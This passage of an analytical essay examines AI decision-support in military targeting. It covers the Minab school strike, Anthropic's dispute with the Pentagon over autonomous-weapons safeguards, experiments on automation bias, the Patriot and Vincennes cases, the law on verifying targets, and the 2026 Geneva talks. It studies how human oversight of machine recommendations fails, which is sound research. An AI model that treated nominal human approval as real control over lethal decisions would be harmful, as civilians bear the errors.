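In an article of 18 March, Albergotti argues that people were to blame. His sources, former military officials and others familiar with aspects of the campaign, said that human analysts had missed public information about the school and changes in the satellite images. He adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information, and a simple internet search would have found the school.

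His first point is a good one, since everything that has emerged about the database and the ignored warnings fits it. But much of his account describes what would normally have happened to a target like this one, so it doesn't rule out that software was involved. His second point is about what AI could have done if somebody had asked it to. A program that summarises an outdated database will produce an outdated summary, which may be more convincing than the database itself.

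By November, accounts of the strike were less favourable to the software. O'Connor writes that media reports citing American officials had attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and "an over-reliance on AI". This is consistent with the earlier findings, because officers who believe that Maven has already cross-checked a target may not check a current photograph. In that case, the stale label caused the error, and misplaced trust in the software kept officers from catching it. But the claim of over-reliance comes from unnamed officials and is much less specific than the evidence about the data.

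On the public evidence, old data was a cause of the strike, and human review failed at several points. There is no good evidence that an AI system chose the school. Excessive trust in AI and the pace of the first day may each have made the mistake harder to catch, but neither has been established as a factor.

The Pentagon could clear up much of this. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred questions about AI's role to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation into the school strike, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the formal investigation would include interviews with everyone from planners to those who carried out the strike. Central Command received the findings in April. An official later explained the delay in releasing them by saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers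 of possible missteps, according to Egypt Independent. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them in late November.

Even if the Pentagon wanted to say what AI contributed to other strikes, it might struggle to do so. After American air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a military spokesperson told Airwars that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. If the military keeps no record of this, it can't compare strikes that used the software with strikes that did not, so it can't show that people reviewing machine suggestions make fewer mistakes.

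Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than in who decides. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. The Pentagon has cut the office best placed to do this checking, its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. Officials told The Intercept (2026) that the remaining staff are not allowed to investigate Minab.

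### Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon also concerned human control, but had little to do with how people review targets. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* reports that Claude was the first AI tool on the government's classified networks. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards that prevented Claude's use in surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that governments had previously used only for firms from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei.

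Anthropic's restriction did not prohibit the reported use of Claude in Iran, because a person approves the strikes planned in Maven. A planner who approved 1,000 strikes at 14 seconds each would also comply with it. The company was trying to ensure that a human was in the loop, but did not try to specify how much time or information that person should have.

The restriction also applied to only one supplier. In October Sankar said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without affecting operations, and was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as models whose weights anyone can download. A company's terms of use are a weak guarantee of human control if the customer can switch to another company within months.

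### What witnesses told Congress in September

In March, in the first weeks of the war, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how extensively the military had used AI in the strikes. At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses questioned the official answer, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

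Cooper had said in the spring that a human always makes the final decision. This does not address the witnesses' concern that a human could make that decision and still not be in control. To address it, an official would have to explain how long reviewers spend on each target, what they can see besides the system's output, and how often they reject a target.

Some supporters of military AI share the witnesses' concern. Summers, who sees the technology as a potential source of advantage, argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present standard of human oversight if they target at machine speed, and wants them to redesign it. He notes that oversight involves more than checking a target. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike *could* be lawful, while a policy adviser asks whether the force *should* carry it out, since even a lawful strike can split an alliance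 or turn a town against troops who need its help. Faster software can gather facts for the policy decision, but people still need time to debate it.

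## How well do people check a machine's recommendations?

Officials who say that a human always decides seldom say how often that human catches mistakes. Psychologists have studied how well people monitor machines since the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals on long watches. In work published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in steps and report its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent within half an hour and kept falling, more slowly, for the rest of a two-hour session.

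Mackworth's observers had to find the signals themselves, whereas an analyst with targeting software has to notice when the software is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, studied this kind of checking by comparing people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

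Eighty students steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. For half of them, an automated aid announced events that needed a response. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

When the aid gave no alert, the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, while those without it missed 0.18. Psychologists call it an error of omission when a person fails to act because a machine gave no alert. The students with the aid also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions even though the gauges or the map contradicted them.

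The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. Overrating it therefore does not explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges tended to make more errors of both kinds.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the findings should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. But students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. Defenders of targeting software can fairly say that the aid improved the overall result, but it also made people much worse at catching the machine's failures, which is a reviewer's job.

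In another experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested several safeguards. Students working in pairs made as many errors as students working alone. Telling students they must verify every instruction did not help, nor did printing "Verify" beside each one. A lesson about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they obeyed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The result for pairs casts some doubt on the value of a second signature. However, Skitka's co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, so a second officer who only reviews might do better.

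### Why a better system can be harder to check

Careful checks find an error half the time if half of a system's recommendations are wrong, but if only one in 20 is wrong, 19 out of 20 checks find nothing, and the reviewer soon learns that checking is mostly wasted effort.

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they are looking for it. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people judged whether two faces belonged to the same person. They missed 25 per cent of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50 per cent when only 10 per cent were. Other researchers have found the same effect in professionals.

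Suppose that people reviewing targets miss errors at those rates. If a poor system makes 1,000 recommendations and half are wrong, the reviewers let through 125 of the 500 errors. If a better system makes only 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, they let through 50. The better system is still safer, but although it makes 80% fewer errors, only 60% fewer get past the reviewers. If the army responds to the improvement by tripling the number of recommendations, 150 errors get through, more than with the poor system.

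In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, tested the effect of a model's accuracy. They asked 208 people online to look for a T among L-like shapes. A simulated machine-learning model drew a box around any T it had supposedly found, and it was right between 50 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

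People did better overall as the model improved. But when it drew a box around an L, those with the 95 per cent model caught fewer of these mistakes than those with the 50 per cent model, even though they only had to look inside the box to see the mistake. When the model missed a T, people were less likely to find it than people in an earlier experiment who had no model at all.

Each person with the best model saw only two false boxes, so the estimate for that group is rough. A follow-up experiment found a similar trend, but it was too weak to rule out chance. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, also found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

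### Nine thousand people and a picture of an aircraft

Few of these experiments involved military decisions, and many had small American samples. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a military task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

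Participants had to say whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, judging by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, with part of the aircraft hidden. After they answered, a supposed team member offered advice, and they could keep or change their answer.

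The researchers varied this adviser at random. It was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, it had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and its advice was either right or wrong. These variations made eight conditions. In a ninth, the participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

The main measure was whether people switched answers after the advice, which they did in 23 per cent of rounds. That figure understates the adviser's influence, because the advice was right or wrong at random and so would have contradicted people's first answer only about half the time. If people switched only when the advice contradicted them, they switched in nearly half of those cases.

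Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on how switching varied with a person's background in AI, which they measured with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background switched after AI advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time. The estimate was 25 per cent for those with somewhat more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers explain this pattern by arguing that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overrate it, and people who know a lot have learned its limits.

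A harder round raised switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by less than two points. Skill at the task mattered more. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. Someone who drops a wrong answer on good advice has used the adviser well, so switching is not in itself an error. Only 25 of 9,016 people answered both AI knowledge questions correctly, so the estimate for the top of the scale rests on a small group. The average practice score was 2.65 out of five, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so it is hard to call people biased for taking advice.

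Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that they tested only one kind of military task, identifying aircraft, and that they tested it on the public rather than on people who do such work. They argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in because fairly junior personnel would do this task and would have no special reason to answer differently.

### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues checked this assumption in May 2025 by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

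They also used a better measure, limited to the easier rounds with AI advice, in which enough of the aircraft was visible for a careful person to work out the answer. They counted switching to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended as automation bias, and not following correct advice as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

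| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not follow correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0 and 3.9 per cent are shares of all the rounds analysed, including those in which the AI's advice was correct. The bottom row is more useful because it covers only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. The cadets followed the advice in about one in 12 of those rounds, and the public in more than one in six.

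The cadets also paid more attention to evidence about the adviser. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it had not, while the public's two rates were nearly the same. (The paper's text and tables give different overall switching rates, but in both the cadets switched much less than the public.) The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but more doubtful that AI was more accurate than people.

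Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than bias in both groups, but their figures of about 45 per cent for aversion are probably too high. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in 45 per cent of rounds, so they should have had about 1,580 easier rounds with AI advice of any kind. Kahn and colleagues count 1,592, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. The researchers also say their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

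The finding about wrong advice is stronger, though its cause is uncertain. The cadets were much better at identifying aircraft, so they had less need of advice, but the gap between them and the public remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex. The cadets were also all at an American academy, took the test three years after the public did, and had volunteered, with 45 per cent of those invited completing it. Kahn and colleagues, one of whom works at West Point, suggest that its training partly explains the gap but say they cannot prove it.

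Even so, the result counts against the view that human review is bound to fail. Downey calls the human-in-the-loop safeguard a "convenient fallacy", partly because operators under time pressure increasingly defer to the machine. The cadets had at most ten seconds for their first answer, and when the AI then gave them wrong advice, they resisted it about 11 times out of 12.

But they did so under favourable conditions. They had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst usually starts from the machine's suggestion. They could also check the advice against the picture. The researchers excluded the harder rounds from this analysis because one of the aircraft's features was completely hidden and nobody could verify the answer. An analyst who has only a score and a machine translation is in much the same position as a cadet in those rounds. The cadets show that trained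 people can resist bad advice when they have independent evidence, so a military that wants to rely on this result has to supply that evidence.

### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Two American air-defence systems have produced fatal mistakes of opposite kinds. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar. In some modes, they identify a threat and let a person decide whether to fire. In others, they fire automatically unless a person stops them.

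During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British and an American aircraft that the system had misidentified, killing three airmen. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement, so a human was in the loop in the full sense.

The operators trusted the Patriot partly because of its reputation for success in the 1991 Gulf War. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to decide, and critics said that the training consisted of rote drills rather than practice in judgment. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, which was reasonable against missiles but deadly when the system misclassified a friendly aircraft as an enemy.

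The Navy gave its people more of the work. Several sailors take part in identifying an aircraft with Aegis, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. Even so, on 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

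Researchers often cite the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, and Kahn and colleagues (2026) write that the crew "rejected" the system's output. The 2024 account says only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, and people who misread a display under fire have not decided to distrust it. The case clearly shows that people can override good data with their own mistaken view of a situation, but it is weaker evidence that the crew were averse to the machine.

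Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, objects to explaining either disaster mainly by the operators' behaviour. He accepts that they made errors, but traces the risk to decisions that procurement officials and contractors had made years earlier about how to develop the software. He attributes the Patriot's malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the program, and doubts that a better organisational culture in the Army would have prevented it. If he is right, better-trained reviewers would have caught some of the software's errors, but the software would have kept making them.

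### What a ten-round test leaves out

A survey experiment can show how people respond to a single piece of advice, but not how they would respond after a month of wartime shifts in which the advice was nearly always right. In the aircraft test, the AI was wrong about half the time and people did not find out after each round whether it had been right, so they could not become complacent from seeing hundreds of good recommendations. The research on rare errors suggests that reviewers in a real targeting office would miss more errors than the cadets did.

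Repetition can also make people check less carefully when the machine is unreliable. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, describes a radiotherapy machine that kept stopping with obscure error messages. Most of the messages meant little, and some operators pressed the P key to resume treatment dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the machine did malfunction, they pressed P again, and one operator unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

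Fatigue is easier to study in a laboratory. For *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) kept 36 active-duty American military personnel awake for about 24 hours. All were trained to search sonar images for objects on the sea floor, and software marked likely targets for them. The participants found about 79 per cent of the main targets when rested and 78 per cent at the end of the night, when they also worked faster.

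When tired, the participants trusted the software less, and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. In the job they were doing, commanders use confidence ratings to help decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object. A targeting office has a similar problem if a tired analyst is as accurate as ever but can no longer tell a solid identification from a shaky one. The experiment did not test tired people without the software, so it cannot show whether the software kept their performance up.

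The cadet experiment could measure only errors of commission, because participants never had to notice anything the adviser had not mentioned. The failure at Minab looks more like an error of omission, since the reviewers apparently had a file that listed the building as military and nothing that prompted them to look again. Skitka's lesson about bias did not reduce errors of omission.

Explanations may not help a hurried reviewer either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or require too much thought, especially among people who know little about AI. Measures that made people verify the output independently worked better.

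Officials also stress that the person who approves a strike is responsible for it. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, tested whether responsibility makes people more careful when they use AI recommendations to screen job applicants. Those who had learned that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly. Those who had been told about their own responsibility did not, which the researchers had not expected. The thought of killing the wrong person may make people more careful when choosing targets than when choosing job applicants, but the result is still a reason not to assume that responsibility alone makes people check recommendations thoroughly.

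Participants in the aircraft test had no superior shouting for more targets, as officers in Gaza described, no daily number to reach, and no orders to accept the AI's answer. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from senior commanders' decisions rather than from a bias in the operator. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name because the rules require him only to check that the target is a man may have no automation bias. He may doubt the machine, as some of Skitka's students did, and approve the name anyway.

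## What does the law require of the people who verify a target?

An officer whose orders require him to check only that a target is a man may have followed them fully, but he and his superiors may still have broken the law of armed conflict. The relevant rules long predate the targeting software. The fullest written version is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

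### The rules and the states they bind

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives. The only people who count as military objectives are members of the enemy's forces and civilians for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. An object counts if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

The rule of proportionality forbids a commander to attack a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage he anticipates. If Christo, the man with the score of seven, is really a shopkeeper, killing him brings no such advantage, and his death counts as harm to civilians.

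Under the Protocol, an attacker who is in doubt must also treat a person as a civilian, and must presume that a house, a school or a place of worship is not in military use. The Protocol sets no numerical threshold for doubt, and read literally, the rule would forbid nearly every attack, because some doubt almost always remains. Britain declared when it ratified the Protocol that the rule covers only substantial doubt remaining after a proper assessment.

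Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective.

More than 170 states have ratified the Protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but they must still follow customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe they are legally obliged to. The United States and Israel both accept distinction and proportionality as custom. The legal scholar Renato Wolf argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025) that the duty to verify is likely custom too, both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups.

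The presumption of civilian status is less settled in customary law. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual used to state that custom contained no such presumption. A July 2023 revision instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Israel's Supreme Court held in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings that the army bears a heavy burden of proof before it treats someone as a lawful target, and that in case of doubt it must verify carefully before attacking. Israeli commanders therefore have a duty to verify even though Israel never joined the Protocol.

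### What a signature proves

Article 57 sets a standard for how targets are checked. A commander does not meet it merely by approving a target, nor does an army breach it merely by using a program that ranks people. Lawyers judge the decision on what the commander knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. A wrongful death therefore does not prove a breach, because a careful reviewer can make a lawful mistake. Careless checking can break the rule even if every target turns out to be a fighter.

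After NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal wrote, as Wolf quotes it, that a commander must set up "an effective intelligence gathering system" and direct his forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly. He has to do both before any file reaches a reviewer. The committee added that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily make them inadequate. Defenders of human review can fairly rely on that if the army has measured how often its precautions work.

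### Where a mistake can enter

Most legal writing about targeting software concentrates on how much time and training the person at the end of the process has. Wolf looks at the choices people make earlier. He argues that since Article 57 exists to prevent mistaken attacks on civilians, it must apply at every stage where a choice affects the risk of such a mistake. He uses Lavender as his example, relying on Abraham's report without assuming that it is accurate.

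He begins with *legal qualification*, the decision that a class of people, such as Hamas operatives, are lawful targets. He sees no sign that Lavender played a substantial part in this decision. But if people define the class too broadly, even a flawless program will pick out civilians. Lawyers disagree about how broad it may be. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that only members with a continuous combat function lose their protection from attack, which would exclude many recruiters and financiers. The United States takes a broader view of membership. On either view, a reviewer who confirms that a man "is Hamas" has not established that he is a lawful target, since Hamas also employed police officers and clerks.

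The next task is *classification*, which means deciding whether each individual belongs to the class. The army must first choose a method. If soldiers reading files make fewer mistakes than software, using soldiers is a possible precaution, although it is slower. Wolf stresses that software is not necessarily less accurate, and where it is more accurate, the same reasoning favours using it.

Somebody must also choose the features used to recognise a target. Sometimes the feature is what makes the person a target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group. More often it is a proxy, which tends to accompany being a target. A uniform is usually an excellent proxy. Changing phones, changing addresses and sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant are much weaker proxies, and none of them makes anyone a lawful target.

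Weak proxies can be informative in combination. In Wolf's hypothetical example, a person who shows all ten of a system's features has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to the class. With nine of them, the chance might be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which one is missing, and with eight it might be 70. A feature can also lower the chance, which might fall to 0.1 per cent if the person is a woman.

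These percentages are useful only if somebody has measured them. Wolf puts measuring the system's error rate first among the possible precautions, because without it nobody can tell how many lives a further check would save. The Israeli army deserves some credit because its staff reportedly checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand. But the result applied only to the threshold in use at the time, and B. said officers later used a lower one for attacks.

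Wolf treats the threshold as a legal choice as well as a technical one. Suppose that 99 per cent of the people who fully match the profile are genuine targets, but only half of all genuine targets fully match it. A commander who insists on a full match will miss the other half. Accepting a 90 per cent match will find more genuine targets but also flag more civilians, and the commander has to weigh these effects against each other. If an extremely high share of the people flagged are civilians and the reviewers do not correct this, the attacks may be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. Wolf does not say how high the share would have to be.

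He is less careful about Lavender's rating from 1 to 100. In one passage he treats it as the probability that someone is a militant, and in another as how closely the person matches the profile. As with Christo's seven, the two can differ greatly.

A person confirms or rejects the software's classification. Wolf describes two ways of doing this. The reviewer can use some of the program's own data to judge whether the conclusion seems plausible, or can check a feature the program has not used. The reported check that each target was male is of the second kind, but it would have added almost nothing if Lavender already used sex as a feature.

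Wolf doubts that a reviewer could retrace the whole calculation in the time available, which is close to Amoore's claim about knowledge. But he concludes, more practically, that if the reviewer cannot repair a bad choice of features, the people who chose them must take their own precautions. An official who says that a human checks every target therefore describes only one point at which the law requires care.

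*Identification and location* come last. In older procedures, soldiers often decide about a person in front of them, so one judgment covers both. With Lavender, the army first classified a named man as a militant and later had to find him, so it could be right about the man and still bomb somebody else. NATO made this kind of mistake in Belgrade in 1999, when it meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but bombed the Chinese embassy. At Minab the missile apparently hit the intended building, but the planners were wrong about what it was. Wolf argues that the duty to verify must cover both errors, since otherwise an army could study a target for weeks and then lawfully bomb its neighbour through carelessness.

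A mobile phone is only a proxy for its owner, and B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones that had changed hands. A face is more closely tied to the person. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) concludes that facial recognition can make identification more accurate, depending on the conditions in which an army uses it. But facial recognition also yields only a probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold.

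Waiting to attack a man until he is at home with his family raises a separate legal problem, even if he has been identified correctly. Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to minimise harm to civilians, and Wolf remarks that attacking people at home would appear to maximise it.

### What is feasible when the list outgrows the staff?

"Feasible" in Article 57 means practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this to mean that an army must take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military burden, such as delay, extra staff or danger to its own troops. Most rules of war do not allow such weighing. For example, an army may not deliberately bomb civilians even if sparing them would put it at a military disadvantage.

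Suppose a program proposes 1,000 names in a day, and 100 of them are civilians. Twenty analysts working ten hours each have 200 hours to review them. A 12-minute check catches 30 per cent of the civilians, and a one-hour check catches 80 per cent. Neither check rejects any fighters.

| | Review all 1,000 names | Review 200 names |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each name | 12 minutes | 1 hour |
| Fighters approved | 900 | 180 |
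| Civilians approved | 70 | 4 |
| Share of approved targets who are civilians | 7.2% | 2.2% |

The duty applies to each attack, and no rule obliges an army to strike everyone on a list by the evening. The army might say that it has time only for 12-minute checks, but it could examine 200 names properly and leave the rest for later. That would leave 720 more fighters alive for now, and some of them may kill people. Wolf does not say how to weigh those fighters against the 66 civilians, and says that the comparison need not use the same standard as proportionality. Two honest officers could reach different answers, which makes the duty hard to enforce.

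In many cases, the circumstances of the attack can settle how much checking the law requires. If a rocket crew is about to fire, an hour's delay may lead to more deaths than it prevents. A junior militant asleep at home poses no such emergency. One Israeli officer told Abraham that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower of a thorough check. But that is a reason to wait, because if killing the man would bring little military advantage, the army loses little by holding off until someone has time to check.

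An army also has some control over how much time its analysts have for each target. Officers who lower the threshold for flagging targets lengthen the list, so they can hardly use its length to excuse poor checks. A poor state need not hire analysts without limit, but it can propose fewer targets. An army's earlier practice is also evidence of which checks are feasible. The Israeli army reportedly halved the human-derived intelligence it required to confirm a Lavender prediction. The old requirement had evidently been feasible at the old pace of attack, so the army would have to explain why the new pace was necessary.

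If B.'s account is accurate, a 20-second check that the target was male very probably fell short of doing everything feasible to verify him, at least for men who posed no immediate threat. The staff of the army's target factory had far more time than that. Units that used the same software but waited to hear a man talk about his part in Hamas's military wing would not be at fault by the same reasoning.

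The failure at Minab looks harder to excuse. The United States had compiled its list of fixed Iranian targets over decades, and current satellite images showed a school. Checking one would have taken almost no effort, and the building would still have been there afterwards. The unreleased findings may offer some explanation, but the number of strikes planned for the first morning is a poor excuse because the planners knew it in advance. Andersin also emphasises the need for time and for teaching commanders enough about these systems to judge their recommendations.

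### What the label "decision support" changes

The law of targeting applies whatever an army calls its software. The label matters under separate rules that govern the machines themselves and require people to test or approve them before use.

The best-known example is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than a human in the loop. It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The United States has said that the meaning of "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the situation. The directive also requires realistic testing, training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

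The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, though it may find candidates and point them out. The directive therefore covers target-finding software inside an armed drone as part of the weapon. It apparently doesn't cover the same software when it runs on a server at headquarters and sends suggestions to an analyst, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The analyst may need tested and understandable software just as much as the drone operator does.

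Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether this requirement covers a program that only makes recommendations.

The case for leaving such programs out of the review is that almost anything can help an army choose a target, including a map or a spreadsheet. If a state had to review them all, its lawyers would have less time for actual weapons. A recommendation also harms nobody until a person acts on it, and Article 57 already governs that person.

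The opposing argument is that the drafters wrote "means or method" as well as "weapon", so they must have had something broader in mind. Mimran, Dahan and their co-authors call the Gospel a means of warfare that Israel should review, even though they deny that it is a weapon. Wolf is writing about verification rather than Article 36, but he too describes classifying people by proxy features as a method of warfare. He would judge the program and its reviewers together, by how many civilians the program wrongly flags and the reviewers fail to catch. Lawyers and engineers can test that before a war, but an analyst looking at one file can't. This seems the better argument for software that proposes particular people or buildings, and it doesn't require anyone to review ordinary equipment such as binoculars.

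Even so, a review might achieve little. Article 36 binds only parties to the Protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Each state conducts its own reviews and need not publish the results. A single review of the systems used by Colonel Yoav's unit would also soon have been out of date, because the unit updated them 150 times in ten days.

### The 2026 talks in Geneva

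States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop an agreement. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft the elements of a possible agreement, and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

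The experts' draft of the previous December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered weapons that, together with their supporting technology, can find, choose and attack targets "without intervention by a human operator". In September the chair explained that the definition depended on what a system can do, according to a United Nations transcript. A ship's gun with an automatic mode could therefore be covered even if a sailor approves every shot. Lavender has no weapon attached, so it would not be covered, however little its reviewers do. If an army connected it to a drone that could fire without approval, the combination would be covered.

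The chair also distinguished between a particular formation chosen by military personnel and a class of targets from which the machine chooses. A weapon that chooses within a class still meets the definition. According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army used Lavender in a similar way, with people defining the class and the program proposing its members. The talks cover this kind of selection only when a weapon is part of the system.

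Under the December draft, states should take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", and should train operators in what their systems can and cannot do. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, called automation bias a threat to meaningful human control. During the September session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the references to preventing and mitigating bias. The provision is slightly odd for weapons that act without an operator's intervention, though it makes sense for the people who launch or supervise them. Analysts who approve a program's suggestions all day have more chances to make this kind of error, but the draft did not cover their software.

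The experts also argued over changing the draft's requirement of "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", which could suggest that the control need not be human. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one on the understanding that humans exercise the control. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. It also said it would carry out legal reviews only as its own obligations required.

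The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the July draft as a basis for a treaty but called for stricter limits. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning, by contrast, may be carrying only civilians by the time a weapon reaches it. A list of houses that a program has linked to militants can go out of date in the same way, but these proposals would not stop an army from using such a list to plan strikes with ordinary weapons.

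By August more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In the transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia saw no need for new prohibitions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs, and warned that another mandate merely to talk would solve nothing.

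The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two more years discussing a possible accord. States agreed to "elaborate" it by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the lack of a mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the result a "significant achievement", and the talks did go further than before by reaching consensus on the experts' report.

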